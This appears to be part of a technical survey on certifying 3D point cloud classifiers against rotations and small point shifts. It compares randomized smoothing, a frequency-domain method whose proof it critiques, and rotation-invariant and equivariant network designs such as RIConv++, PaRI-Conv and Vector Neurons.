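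A cloud of 1,024 points with the same certified radius needs a grid four times finer in each of three dimensions, or 64 times as many rotations. A larger grid also requires stricter confidence limits for each vote, because a single wrong limit invalidates the whole certificate. Chu and colleagues divide the permitted error of 0.1% equally among the grid rotations.

### What TPC certifies

The following results are certified accuracies on ModelNet40 for PointNets with 64 points. Chu and colleagues converted the 3DCertify figures from certified ratios.

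| Rotation | Range | TPC | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|---|
| About z | ±20° | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| About z | ±60° | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| About z | ±180° | 81.3% | not reported |
| Three successive axes | ±5° each | 69.2% | 49.6% |
| About any axis | up to 5° | 78.5% | not reported |
| About any axis | up to 10° | 69.2% | not reported |
| About any axis | up to 15° | 55.5% | not reported |

Smoothing certifies z-rotations over the full circle, with certified accuracy only three percentage points lower than at ±20°. At ±60°, smoothing and 3DCertify have about the same certified accuracy. The conversion assumes that 3DCertify's network classifies about 85% of objects correctly; a direct count put its certified accuracy at ±60° at about 88%.

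The advantage is clear for three axes. Three rotations of up to 5° each combine into one rotation of at most 10° about some axis, so the 69.2% for 10° also applies to the fourth row. Accuracy then falls quickly, and 15° is still much less than the rotation that would lay an object on its side. Coordinate noise is inefficient for certifying rotations because it must protect against every displacement of the same total size, including those that destroy the object's shape.

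Chu and colleagues also tried smoothing with random 3×3 matrices, which covers stretching and shearing along with rotation. This method certified 59.9% of objects against linear distortions of size up to 0.2, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to the matrix entries. Rotations of up to about 8° fall within that limit.

More points help smoothing but loosen propagated bounds. For z-rotations of ±3°, TPC's certified accuracy rose from 87.4% with 128 points to 90.5% with 1,024, while 3DCertify's fell by more than half. For ±180°, TPC's rose from 73.6% with 16 points to 84.6% with 512, then fell slightly to 83.8% with 1,024. Smoothing benefits because larger clouds make the base classifier more accurate, and the certificate depends only on that classifier's votes. Chu and colleagues could therefore also replace PointNet with CurveNet, a newer network that gathers features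 along paths through neighbouring points. This raised certified accuracy from 81.3% to 85.4% for rotations of ±180° and from 64.3% to 86.2% for twists of ±180°.

Despite these gains, TPC's guarantee is weaker than 3DCertify's, since each of its certificates may be wrong with 0.1% probability. Chu and colleagues also trained the base classifiers on transformed objects so that they would give consistent answers.

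### Comparing four networks with 3DeformRS

Smoothing works with any network, so researchers can also use it to compare architectures. *3DeformRS* (Pérez et al., 2022) certified PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and CurveNet on ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, with 1,024 points per object. It covered seven deformations: rotation, translation, general affine maps, twisting, tapering, shearing and noise on every coordinate.

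For rotations they draw the random angle uniformly from [−λ, λ] instead of from a bell curve. Moving this interval by α pushes a fraction α/(2λ) of it outside the old range. At worst, A loses that share of the votes and B gains it, so A stays ahead if

α < λ(p_A − p_B).

With λ = 40°, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, the certified angle is 36°.

Pérez and colleagues compared 3DeformRS with 3DCertify on the same trained PointNets. Against z-rotations of ±3°, 3DeformRS certified 97.6% to 100% of the correctly classified objects at every cloud size. At 1,024 points it certified all of them, while 3DCertify certified 37.1%. This confirms that most of 3DCertify's failures there came from loose bounds, although the smoothed vote is strictly a different classifier.

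3DeformRS was also faster than 3DCertify. On the same processor, with 64 points, 3DCertify took about 13,000 seconds for ±1° and 89,000 for ±10°, while 3DeformRS took about 40 seconds per noise level regardless of the angle. Pérez and colleagues tried at most 18 noise levels in this comparison, for a total of at most about 12 minutes.

The ranking of networks depends heavily on how each was trained. The table gives average certified radii, converted from radians. For rotations about three axes, the radius limits the sum of the three angles.

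| Network | z, ModelNet40 | z, ScanObjectNN | Three axes, ModelNet40 | Three axes, ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 151° | 17° | 12° | 9° |
| PointNet++ | 83° | 22° | 14° | 13° |
| DGCNN | 74° | 18° | 15° | 11° |
| CurveNet | 44° | 29° | 19° | 17° |

CurveNet has the largest average radius for seven of the ten variants of these deformations on each dataset. PointNet has the smallest for seven on ModelNet40 (nine according to the running text) and for eight on ScanObjectNN. But PointNet has by far the largest for z-rotations on ModelNet40, where its training included them. Its radius for these rotations is 151° there and 17° on ScanObjectNN, where its training did not include them. Similarly, CurveNet leads on translation in ModelNet40 because its training included random shifts.

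Pérez and colleagues tested this by training PointNet++ and DGCNN on deformed objects. Training on a deformation raised certified accuracy against it, and training on twists also raised certified accuracy against rotations. Accuracy on unmodified objects changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Training therefore explains at least as much of the ranking as architecture does.

Two features of the method weaken its certificates. Pérez and colleagues choose the noise level that gives each cloud its largest radius, but each noise level defines a different vote. An attacked cloud might lead to a different choice, which the proof does not cover. Taking the best of 18 attempts also raises the possible error from 0.1% to as much as 1.8%.

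The second weakness affects every deformation that is not additive. Let T(δ) be a deformation with parameters δ. The proof compares votes on T(ε)P with votes on T(δ + ε)P. But in use, the classifier receives the deformed cloud T(δ)P and applies its own random deformation T(ε), so it votes on T(ε)T(δ)P. The clouds T(δ + ε)P and T(ε)T(δ)P are the same for z-rotation, twisting, shearing and translation, but differ for rotations about several axes, tapering and affine maps. The three-axis radii in the table are therefore not strictly proven for a rotated input. The mismatch is small when both rotations are small, but a proof would have to bound it, as TPC's grid does.

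### Smoothing uniformly over all rotations

The formula for uniform noise treats the angle as a position on a line, where shifting the interval always moves part of it outside its original range. But angles lie on a circle, so if λ = 180°, the part that leaves at one end comes back at the other and the distribution does not change. The vote shares are then identical for every z-rotation of the object.

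The same is true of general rotations. SO(3) has a uniform distribution, called the Haar measure, with the property that if Q is a uniformly random rotation and R is any fixed rotation, then QR is also uniformly random. For any label y,

Pr[h(Q(RP)) = y] = Pr[h((QR)P) = y] = Pr[h(QP) = y].

The left side is y's vote share for the rotated cloud, and the right side is its share for the original. These shares are equal for every R, so the exact vote is invariant for any base classifier. This method requires no radius or grid, and A needs only the largest share, however small its lead. For z-rotations of ±180°, about 991 of 1,000 votes must agree with Gaussian smoothing at σ = 90°, whereas with uniform smoothing 550 are enough to show at 99.9% confidence that A has a majority.

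The random rotations must be uniform for the equality above to hold. Drawing three angles uniformly and multiplying the single-axis rotation matrices makes some orientations more likely than others. One correct method is to draw four independent standard normal numbers, scale the resulting vector to length 1, and use it as a quaternion, a four-number description of a rotation.

The drawback is that most copies show the object tilted or upside down. The success of Zhao and colleagues' rotation attack suggests that a PointNet trained only on upright objects would assign these copies to many different classes. The base classifier therefore has to learn each object in every orientation, and it can't use the fact that chairs usually stand on their legs. Neither Chu and colleagues nor Pérez and colleagues report the accuracy of such a vote over all of SO(3).

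Sampling also makes the invariance approximate. Runs on an object and its rotated copy draw different rotations, so they may disagree when the top labels have similar vote shares. Establishing a majority at 99.9% confidence typically takes about 240 votes for a label with a true share of 60% and about 24,000 for one with 51%. A system can abstain when the result is unclear. Reusing the same 1,000 rotations would make the answers repeatable but would not restore invariance, because rotating the object changes the orientations the base classifier receives.

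### Small shifts of every point

The coordinate noise in TPC's grid also gives certificates in its own right. Chu and colleagues report these certified accuracies for PointNet on ModelNet40:

| Total displacement (ℓ2) | 16 points | 64 points | 256 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74.1% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
| 0.1 | 61.9% | 70.8% | 77.3% |

The rise from left to right is partly an effect of the measure. An attacker with a total of 0.1 can move one point by 0.1. If the attacker moves all points equally, each can move by 0.025 in a cloud of 16 points but only by 0.006 in a cloud of 256.

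Bound propagation works better than smoothing when every coordinate may move by up to a fixed amount. A shift of 0.01 in each coordinate has a Euclidean length of 0.14 for 64 points and 0.28 for 256, and the smoothing certificate must cover that full distance. Using smoothing, Chu and colleagues certified 64.4% of objects against such shifts at 64 points and 47.0% at 256, compared with 70.9% and 67.0% for 3DCertify, which uses bound propagation.

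Denoising each noisy copy before classifying it can improve the vote. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* describes this for images, with a denoising network followed by an ordinary classifier. The proof stays the same because the two networks together are just another base classifier.

### The frequency-domain method

*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, by Zhou, Wang and Chen (November 2025), introduces a different approach called FreqCert, which links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes the eigenvectors of the resulting graph's Laplacian matrix. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every point. These numbers vary slowly across the object in the first eigenvectors and faster in later ones, so the eigenvectors are ordered from low to high frequency.

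FreqCert keeps the first 128 eigenvectors and defines each point's dominant frequency as the eigenvector with the largest squared value at that point. It divides the 128 frequencies into 32 bands and draws a sub-cloud of 128 points for each band, favouring points whose dominant frequency is near the middle of the band. DGCNN labels the 32 sub-clouds, and FreqCert outputs the majority label. According to the proof, a small displacement changes few dominant frequencies, so only a few points change sub-clouds and the majority label stays the same.

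Zhou and colleagues report some certified accuracy on ModelNet40 up to a total displacement of 0.12, while their smoothing baseline certified nothing beyond 0.02. The proof for their method does not support these results, because it only accounts for which points belong to which sub-cloud. If an attacker moves all 1,024 points slightly, all 32 sub-clouds change shape even when no point changes sub-cloud, and the proof does not limit how DGCNN's output changes in response. This kind of argument works against an attacker who adds or deletes a few points, because most sub-clouds then stay unchanged.

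There are other errors in the details:

- The proof keeps the eigenvectors fixed, although they depend on the distances between points, which the attacker changes.
- It uses the inequality 2x + x² < x/2 for x below 1/4. This is false for every positive x; at x = 0.1, the two sides are 0.21 and 0.05.
- It moves a factor of √128 from the denominator to the numerator, which makes the final radius 64 times too large. If the experiments used the printed formula, correcting this alone would reduce 0.12 to about 0.002.

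FreqCert may still be a useful defence in practice. It kept over 70% accuracy under a standard gradient attack with a total displacement of 1.0, but this is little evidence that it would withstand attacks designed around the sub-clouds.

Zhou and colleagues also call it, to the best of their knowledge, the first certification framework for point clouds under continuous ℓ2 perturbations, and the published AAAI-26 version keeps the claim. The claim is wrong, because Chu and colleagues published the ℓ2 results above more than three years earlier, in 2022, as did Pérez and colleagues for all four of their networks. Zhou and colleagues argue that smoothing needs a fixed number of inputs, but an ℓ2 attack leaves the number of points unchanged. They also argue that small shifts disrupt the links between neighbours, but the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, however it links its points.

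Their baseline was also weak because it used noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on every coordinate. That is half the radius of the unit sphere that contains each object, and it leaves little of the shape to recognise. With noise levels chosen for each cloud, Pérez and colleagues report an average certified displacement of 0.10 for DGCNN on ModelNet40, close to the largest displacement at which FreqCert reportedly certifies anything.

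## Networks built on distances, angles and local reference frames

A vote over uniformly random rotations is exactly invariant only if the certifier could count infinitely many votes. A network can be invariant in a single evaluation if its input contains nothing that depends on orientation. Dot products have this property. For any rotation R and any vectors u and v,

(Ru)ᵀ(Rv) = uᵀRᵀRv = uᵀv,

so lengths and angles, which follow from dot products, stay the same. Let φ(P) be a collection of such quantities and g any network that receives only φ(P). Then

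f(RP) = g(φ(RP)) = g(φ(P)) = f(P).

This rotation invariance is a deterministic certificate for every cloud and every angle, and it requires no extra computation. Certified accuracy against general rotations therefore equals ordinary test accuracy.

Here is the calculation for a point p with neighbours a and b, before and after a 90° turn about the vertical axis, which sends (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z):

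| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| p | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| a | (1, 3, 0) | (−3, 1, 0) |
| b | (1, 0, 4) | (0, 1, 4) |
| Distance p to a | 3 | 3 |
| Distance p to b | 4 | 4 |
| Distance a to b | 5 | 5 |
| Cosine of the angle at a | 9/15 = 0.6 | 9/15 = 0.6 |

The proof holds for any network g applied to the features φ. The hard part is choosing φ so that it keeps enough information about the shape. *RIConv++* (Zhang, Hua and Yeung, 2022) replaced the coordinates that PointNet++ and DGCNN receive with distances and angles. When training objects were rotated only about the vertical axis and test objects were rotated arbitrarily, this raised accuracy on ModelNet40 from 28.6% to 89.0% for PointNet++ and from 20.6% to 90.2% for DGCNN.

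### Distances and angles around a point

The point-pair feature describes two points by four numbers: their distance, the angle between their surface normals (the directions perpendicular to the surface), and the angle each normal makes with the line joining the points. Chen and Cong (2022) point out a limitation in *The Devil is in the Pose*, which is that the second point and its normal can rotate together around the first point's normal without changing any of these numbers.

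Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2019) introduced RIConv, which works without normals, in *Rotation Invariant Convolutions for 3D Point Clouds Deep Learning*. For each point p, it computes the centroid m of the neighbourhood and uses the line from p to m as a reference. Each neighbour x gets four features: its distances to p and m, and the angles at p and m between the reference line and the lines to x. If m is the midpoint of a and b in the example, a gets (3, 2.5, 53.1°, 73.7°) and b gets (4, 2.5, 36.9°, 106.3°).

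These features determine a neighbour's position along the reference line and its distance from the line, but not its angle around the line. For example, if four neighbours share the same position along the line and the same distance from it, and form two opposite pairs, their features are the same whether they make a right-angled cross or a narrow X.

RIConv++ adds information about this missing direction. It first replaces the reference line with a local reference axis, the direction in which the neighbours spread least, which is close to the normal on most surfaces. Four features then relate each neighbour to p, and four more relate it to the next neighbour clockwise. With the first four alone, accuracy was 88.4%, and with all eight it was 91.2%. Keeping only two, d and φ, gave 83.3%. (Zhang and colleagues call these two the distance features, although their formula defines φ as an angle.)

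### Coordinates in a local reference frame

A local reference frame keeps more. It consists of three perpendicular axes computed from a point's neighbourhood, which form the columns of a matrix L. The neighbour x then has the coordinates Lᵀ(x − p). If the frame turns with the object, L becomes RL, and

(RL)ᵀ(Rx − Rp) = LᵀRᵀR(x − p) = Lᵀ(x − p).

A neighbour's coordinates in a local reference frame are rotation-invariant and give its full position. *Rotation-Invariant Point Convolution With Multiple Equivariant Alignments* (Thomas, 2020) uses this to make any convolutional layer for points rotation-invariant.

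Invariant features of individual patches lose how neighbouring patches are oriented relative to each other. Chen and Cong illustrate this with a face. If the eyes and mouth each turn about their own centres, a smiling face becomes an angry one, but the invariant features of each patch stay the same. A layer that combines these features with fixed weights therefore gives the same output for both faces.

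The PaRI-Conv network makes its weights depend on how each neighbour's frame is placed relative to the central point's frame. The first axis of each frame is the surface normal, and the second is derived from the direction towards the neighbours' average position. The network describes each pair of frames by the point-pair feature and an azimuth angle in each frame, measured around its first axis. Adding these angles raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.3%.

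Local features also lose information about where a point lies on an object. Points in the middle of a flat tabletop, for example, all have the same normal and similar distances to their neighbours, so these features can't show where on the table they lie. *Rotation invariant point cloud analysis* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with LGR-Net, which combines local distances and angles with coordinates in a single frame for the whole object. On ScanObjectNN, the local part alone reached 71.3% accuracy, the global part alone 71.6%, and the two together 81.2%.

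### Mirror images and other lookalikes

The proof that distances and angles are invariant to rotation uses only RᵀR = I, which also holds for reflections. A left shoe and its mirror-image right shoe therefore have the same distances and angles. Distinguishing them requires a signed quantity such as u·(v × w), which changes sign under reflection. Coordinates in a right-handed local frame contain this information.

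Chen and Cong noticed that PaRI-Conv assigns similar features to the left and right wings of an aircraft. They assume this is because a reflection preserves the relative poses of neighbouring structures. But a reflection reverses the sign of each azimuth, so the features can match exactly only if they do not depend on that sign. The paper's proof takes every angle to lie between 0° and 180°, so azimuths of 30° to the left and 30° to the right have the same value. If the code does the same, the features do not fully determine the pair of frames, contrary to the paper's claim.

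Some clouds that are not mirror images also share their distances. Take these two sets of four points in a plane:

- A: (0, 0), (4, 0), (1, 1), (3, 1), a trapezium
- B: (0, 0), (4, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1), a kite

In both shapes, the six distances are √2, √2, 2, √10, √10 and 4. A network that received only this list would have to give both shapes the same label. A table that shows which two points each distance belongs to determines the cloud up to rotation, translation and reflection. But this table has 523,776 entries for 1,024 points, so most designs keep to small neighbourhoods and accept some ambiguity, which lowers accuracy but doesn't invalidate the certificate.

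### Where the invariance breaks

The proof assumes that φ really is invariant, and some common steps in these networks can violate this.

Local reference frames are the main problem, because for some neighbourhoods no rule can produce a frame that turns with the object. Suppose a rotation Q, other than the identity I, maps a neighbourhood onto itself, as a quarter turn does for a square grid. If the neighbourhood's frame is L, the frame after rotation must be QL. But the rotated points are the same set as before, so the frame must also still be L, and QL = L only if Q = I. Any program that returns a frame for such a neighbourhood has made an arbitrary choice, perhaps based on the order of the points or the direction of the coordinate axes.

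Nearly symmetric neighbourhoods cause sudden jumps in local reference frames. Many frames take their first axis in the direction of greatest spread. On a flat patch with a variance of 1.001 in one direction and 1.000 in the perpendicular direction, the axis lies along the first. If the 1.001 falls to 0.999, the axis turns by 90°. A rotation changes neither variance, so in exact arithmetic the frame still turns with the object, but rounding can change which variance is computed as larger. PaRI-Conv's second axis has a similar weakness. On a flat patch with evenly spread neighbours, it has no direction because the neighbours' average position coincides with the point itself.

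RIConv's reference line vanishes in the same situation, and the network then uses the farthest neighbour in place of m. In a symmetric neighbourhood several neighbours may be equally far away, so the choice is arbitrary again. RIConv++ does not use the two axes along the surface, which are the least stable. In a test on six scanned models with added noise and half the points, errors in its axis were more often small and less often large than errors in a standard frame or RIConv's reference line.

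Nearest-neighbour search can also end in a tie. A point on a square grid has four equally distant nearest neighbours, so a search for three has to drop one. If the points keep their order and the arithmetic is exact, the search drops the same one after a rotation. Reordering the points or rounding their coordinates can change which one it drops.

RIConv and RIConv++ pick representative points by farthest point sampling, which starts from one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. If sampling starts from the first point in the list, reordering the list changes the sample and possibly the label. If it starts from a random point, two runs on the same cloud may differ. Starting from the point farthest from the centroid would solve both problems unless there is a tie.

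The certificate applies when the same set of points is rotated as a whole. If the object turns and a sensor scans it again, the sensor records different points, which the proof does not cover.

Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, tested statistically for violations of rotation invariance in RIConv and RIConv++ on ModelNet40. They found no significant loss of similarity in the networks' internal features between z-rotations of 80° and 120°. This suggests that violations are rare or small on ordinary objects. However, averaging over objects can hide a few changed labels, and comparing two angles misses any error that is equally large at both.

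### Accuracy under unseen rotations

Papers in this area report three settings, written as training rotations/test rotations: z/z, z/SO(3) and SO(3)/SO(3). The z/SO(3) setting tests invariance, because the training set contains no tilted objects. *Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) still follows this protocol. The settings vary somewhat between papers. For example, Zhao, Yang and colleagues use "z" for objects they didn't rotate at all. PointNet's reported z/SO(3) accuracy on ModelNet40 ranges from 12.8% to 21.6%.

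The table gives accuracies for 1,024 points. The ScanObjectNN column uses the version with background points.

| Network | ModelNet40, z/z | ModelNet40, z/SO(3) | ModelNet40, SO(3)/SO(3) | ScanObjectNN, z/SO(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.2% | 16.4% | 75.5% | 16.7% |
| DGCNN | 92.2% | 20.6% | 81.1% | 17.7% |
| RIConv | 86.5% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 78.4% |
| LGR-Net (normals on ModelNet40) | 90.9% | 90.9% | 91.1% | 81.2% |
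| RIConv++ | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 85.6% |
| PaRI-Conv | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 83.3% |
| PaRI-Conv with normals | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.3% | not reported |

These results are far better than those of the other methods for general rotations. Randomized smoothing certified 55.5% of ModelNet40 objects for rotations of up to 15°, although with only 64 points. RIConv++ reaches 91.2% for all angles if its implementation is exactly invariant. Counting the test objects whose predicted label changes after a rotation would check this more directly than comparing the first two columns, where the accuracies can be equal even if different objects are misclassified.

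Without normals, the first axis of PaRI-Conv's local frame runs from the object's centre to the point. On ScanObjectNN, background points shift that centre, and this version reached only 77.8%. Computing the axis from the local neighbourhood instead raised the result to 83.3%.

A more recent network, DiPVNet, reached 91.4% on ModelNet40 and 87.5% on ScanObjectNN under z/SO(3). *Hierarchical Direction Perception via Atomic Dot-Product Operators for Rotation-Invariant Point Clouds Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as state of the art, but the paper's tables omit PaRI-Conv's 92.4% with normals. They also omit RISurConv, a 2024 successor to RIConv++, although the paper cites it. DiPVNet combines its invariant features with equivariant ones, which turn with the object.

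DiPVNet is only approximately rotation-invariant. One of its modules averages the cloud's responses along 36 fixed directions, roughly 34° apart. An average over all directions would be invariant, but rotating the object changes the responses along these 36. Hu and colleagues found experimentally that the number of directions matters little, but a certificate would need a bound on the remaining error.

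Invariance lowers accuracy somewhat when objects are already aligned. Chen and Cong trained PaRI-Conv on unrotated objects with ordinary coordinates as input and reached 93.8% accuracy with normals, compared with 92.4% for the invariant version. Without normals, the figures were 93.2% and 91.4%. Part of the gap probably arises because invariance discards orientation, which helps distinguish a bed lying flat from a similarly shaped wardrobe standing upright. Replacing LGR-Net's invariant global coordinates with aligned ones raised its accuracy on ScanObjectNN by about six percentage points.

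### Moved and added points

Rotation invariance does not protect against an attacker who moves or adds points, since moving or adding points changes the distances and angles. Local features may amplify the change. Suppose RIConv's reference line is 0.01 long in a neighbourhood of 16 points. Moving one neighbour by 0.32 can shift the centroid by 0.02 and reverse the line, which changes the features of all the other neighbours too.

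Chowdhury and colleagues randomly displaced all points in subsets of five datasets and measured how much the similarity of a network's internal features fell when the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.005 to 0.05. On ModelNet40, similarity fell by 0.54 for RIConv++, 0.53 for RISurConv and 0.45 for RIConv, which are all rotation-invariant, but by 0.14 for PointNet and 0.11 for DGCNN. The three invariant networks were among the most fragile on four of the five datasets. PointNet++, which is not invariant, also had a drop of 0.45, so invariance isn't the only possible cause. An attacker who chooses the displacements can do at least as much damage as random noise.

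Training can reduce this sensitivity. Chowdhury and colleagues retrained the networks to give similar features to clean, rotated, noisy and partly hidden copies of an object, and tested them on ten ModelNet40 classes with 15 types of corruption. Retraining raised the average accuracy of RIConv++ from 77.5% to 82.3%, level with the best ordinary network, PointMLP, but lowered that of RISurConv from 69.1% to 60.9%.

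## Networks whose features rotate with the input

A network that starts from distances and angles discards information about direction before its first layer, so it can confuse a smiling face with an angry one. An equivariant network keeps this information through all the hidden layers because its features rotate with the object. A late layer can therefore still compare the direction of the mouth with that of the eyes. Only the last step reduces the features to numbers that do not depend on orientation.

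### From equivariant layers to a certificate

For a layer L that takes a set of vectors X, equivariance means L(RX) = R L(X) for every rotation R. Two equivariant layers in succession give

L₂(L₁(RP)) = L₂(R L₁(P)) = R L₂(L₁(P)),

so the pair is equivariant, and so is a chain of any length. Thomas, Kearnes and colleagues (2018), in *Tensor field networks*, use this to reduce the proof for a whole network to a proof for each layer. Let V(P) be the output of the chain and g a last step with g(RV) = g(V). Then

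f(RP) = g(V(RP)) = g(R V(P)) = g(V(P)) = f(P).

As with invariant features, this certifies every cloud against every rotation of its points without extra computation. The proof holds for any weights, so it doesn't depend on the training data. According to *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026), a main advantage of building symmetry into a network is that the symmetry stays exact on inputs unlike any in the training set.

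### Vector Neurons

The simplest way to make features rotate exactly with the input is to replace each number in the hidden layers with a 3D vector. *Vector Neurons* (Deng et al., 2021) describes each point, or the whole object, by a list of vectors v₁, …, v_C. Rotating the object applies the same rotation to each vector.

A linear layer computes each output as a weighted sum of input vectors, w₁v₁ + … + w_Cv_C. Each weight multiplies a whole vector, so the layer never mixes an x-coordinate with a y-coordinate. Rotating the inputs gives w₁Rv₁ + … + w_CRv_C = R(w₁v₁ + … + w_Cv_C), so the layer is equivariant. It has no bias term, because a constant vector would not rotate with the input.

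The activation function needs more care. The ordinary ReLU sets negative coordinates to 0, and which coordinates are negative depends on the orientation. Vector Neurons instead clip along a direction that the layer computes from its input. Two sets of learned weights produce two vectors, q and k:

- If q·k ≥ 0, the output is q.
- If q·k < 0, the output is q − (q·k/‖k‖²)k, which removes the part of q that points against k and keeps the rest.

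Both q and k rotate with the object, while q·k and ‖k‖ stay the same, so the output rotates too. (The code adds a small constant to ‖k‖ to avoid dividing by zero, which changes nothing in this argument.)

Here is the calculation for two vectors, before and after a 90° rotation that sends (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z). The weights give q = v₁ − v₂ and k = v₂.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 2) |
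| v₂ = k | (1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| q | (0, −1, 2) | (1, 0, 2) |
| q·k | −1 | −1 |
| Output, q + ½k | (0.5, −0.5, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 2) |
| Output · v₁ | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary ReLU of q | (0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 2) |

Rotating the first output, (0.5, −0.5, 2), gives the second. The ordinary ReLU fails this check because rotating its first output, (0, 0, 2), about the vertical axis leaves it unchanged, so it does not match the second.

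Pooling can take the mean over all points, which is linear and therefore equivariant. Max pooling also has an equivariant version, which computes a direction kₙ for every point n in each channel and keeps the vector vₙ with the largest vₙ·kₙ. Rotation does not change these scores, so the same point is selected. Ties are again a problem, because rounding can break them differently after a rotation. Litany and colleagues used the mean in their main experiments because it was slightly more accurate, and it is also safer for a certificate.

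The network makes its last equivariant features invariant by taking inner products, since (Rv)·(Rt) = v·t for any rotation R. Taking the products of all pairs of C feature vectors would give C² numbers, so a small equivariant network computes three vectors t₁, t₂ and t₃, and the layer outputs the 3C products of the features with them. Ordinary layers can then process these numbers without losing the invariance.

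The three vectors act like a local reference frame, but they need not be perpendicular or have length 1. This removes the arbitrary choice that made frames fail on symmetric shapes. For example, if a quarter turn Q maps a cloud onto itself, the cloud's averaged feature v must satisfy Qv = v, so v lies along the axis of symmetry and gives the network no information about other directions.

Like distances and angles, weighted sums and inner products cannot tell a left shoe from a right one.

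The construction can replace the layers of existing architectures. This is straightforward for DGCNN because rotation doesn't change the distances between vector features, so every point keeps its neighbours. PointNet processes each point alone, and applying a weight to a single vector can only lengthen, shorten or reverse it. Litany and colleagues therefore let the first layer of their PointNet take neighbouring points as input too. They also drop the input T-Net. *VN-Transformer* (2022) extends the framework to attention.

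### Spherical harmonics and the allowed products

Vectors are one of several kinds of feature that rotate in a predictable way. Thomas and colleagues sort these by an order l. A feature of order l consists of 2l + 1 numbers, and a rotation R multiplies them by a fixed matrix D^l(R) of that size:

- Order 0 is a single number, which does not change.
- Order 1 is a vector, and D¹(R) is R itself.
- Order 2 is a symmetric 3×3 matrix whose diagonal sums to zero. It has five independent entries and can describe, for example, how a neighbourhood stretches in different directions.

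Spherical harmonics produce such features from a direction. For each order l, the function Y^l turns a unit vector u into 2l + 1 numbers that satisfy Y^l(Ru) = D^l(R) Y^l(u). Y⁰ is a constant and Y¹ is proportional to u. A Tensor Field Network builds its filters from spherical harmonics. To pass a message from one point to another, it computes Y^l for the direction between them and multiplies the result by a learned function of their distance. Rotation doesn't change the distance, so the filter rotates correctly whatever function the network learns.

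The filter then has to combine with the features of the sending point, and here most products break equivariance. Take the vectors u = (1, 0, 2) and v = (1, 1, 0) from the example above. They have nine products of coordinates. The product of the two x-coordinates is 1 before the turn and 0 after it, so it is neither invariant nor part of a recognisable vector on its own. But certain combinations do work:

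- The dot product u·v is 1 before and after the turn. This is a feature of order 0.
- The cross product u × v is (−2, 2, 1) before the turn and (−2, −2, 1) after it, which is the first result turned by 90°. This is a feature of order 1.
- The remaining five numbers form a feature of order 2.

These account for all nine, since 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. In general, a filter of order a and a feature of order b can produce outputs of every order from |a − b| to a + b. Each output is a sum of the products weighted by fixed constants called Clebsch-Gordan coefficients. The network learns the functions of distance and how to weight the outputs, but not these constants.

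These networks can use the cross product to compute the signed quantity w·(u × v), so unlike Vector Neurons, they can distinguish mirror images. Thomas and colleagues trained a small network on eight block shapes, each in one orientation, and tested it on randomly rotated copies. It classified all of them correctly, including two shapes that are mirror images of each other.

The angular part of each filter is fixed, which limits what a layer can express. *SE(3)-Transformers* (Fuchs, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) loosens this constraint with attention. The network computes an equivariant query for each point and an equivariant key for each of its neighbours, and their inner product determines the weight of the neighbour's message. The weights are invariant and the messages are equivariant, so the weighted sum is equivariant.

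Fuchs and colleagues also measured how exactly their network's output rotates with its input. They predicted the motion of five charged particles, once rotating the input and once rotating the output. The relative difference between the two sets of predicted positions was 0.0000003 for their network, which is rounding error, and 0.167 for an ordinary attention network. An error as small as 0.0000003 can change a label only if two classes have almost identical scores.

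### Sixty rotations are not all rotations

Some networks described as equivariant are exactly equivariant only for a finite set of rotations. *Equivariant Point Network for 3D Point Cloud Analysis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EPN, which can use the 60 rotations that map a regular icosahedron onto itself. EPN stores one feature per rotation at each point. If the object turns by one of the 60 rotations, the stored features only swap places, and pooling over all 60 gives the same result as before. For any other rotation, exact equivariance would require features that EPN never computed.

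The smallest nonzero rotation among these is 72°, so the proof covers 60 isolated orientations but no smaller turns, such as 1°. Chen and colleagues call their method a good approximation of the continuous case and suggest training on rotated data to reduce the error. This may well work in practice, but it doesn't extend the proof to other rotations.

A finite group larger than the icosahedral group, which has 60 rotations, would not help, because it would not cover the space of rotations more evenly. Every such group consists of turns about a single axis, with or without half-turns that flip this axis. *You Only Hypothesize Once* (2021) calls the icosahedral group the largest finite subgroup of SO(3), which is not quite right, because the 360 rotations by whole degrees about one axis also form a group.

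The 60 rotations could still reduce the range of angles that another proof has to cover. Every rotation lies within about 44.5° of one of them, so if a second method proved that EPN's label is stable for all rotations up to 44.5°, the symmetry would extend this to all of SO(3). At present, 44.5° is too large an angle to certify, since TPC's certified accuracy had already fallen to 55.5% at 15°.

EPN saves computation by alternating between a convolution over neighbouring points and one over neighbouring rotations. With 20 weights for the points and 12 for the rotations, the two separate convolutions take 32 steps per feature, while a combined one would take 20 × 12 = 240. EPN still has to store up to 60 features per point. *E2PN* (Zhu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2022) reduces this number by storing features for directions on a sphere instead of full rotations, and reports much lower memory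 use. *Platonic Transformers* (2025) builds attention on the same kind of group and claims approximate equivariance with the same amount of computation as a standard Transformer.

Networks that learn equivariance from rotated data have no guarantee, even for a finite list of rotations. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) trained an ordinary image network on rotations of up to ±180°. The network still had an equivariance error of 0.18, and its accuracy ranged from 85.0% to 86.5% across the four quarter turns. More training data can reduce the error. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) found that the error fell steadily as the number of training samples grew, even without rotated copies, because turbulent flow contains similar patterns in many orientations.

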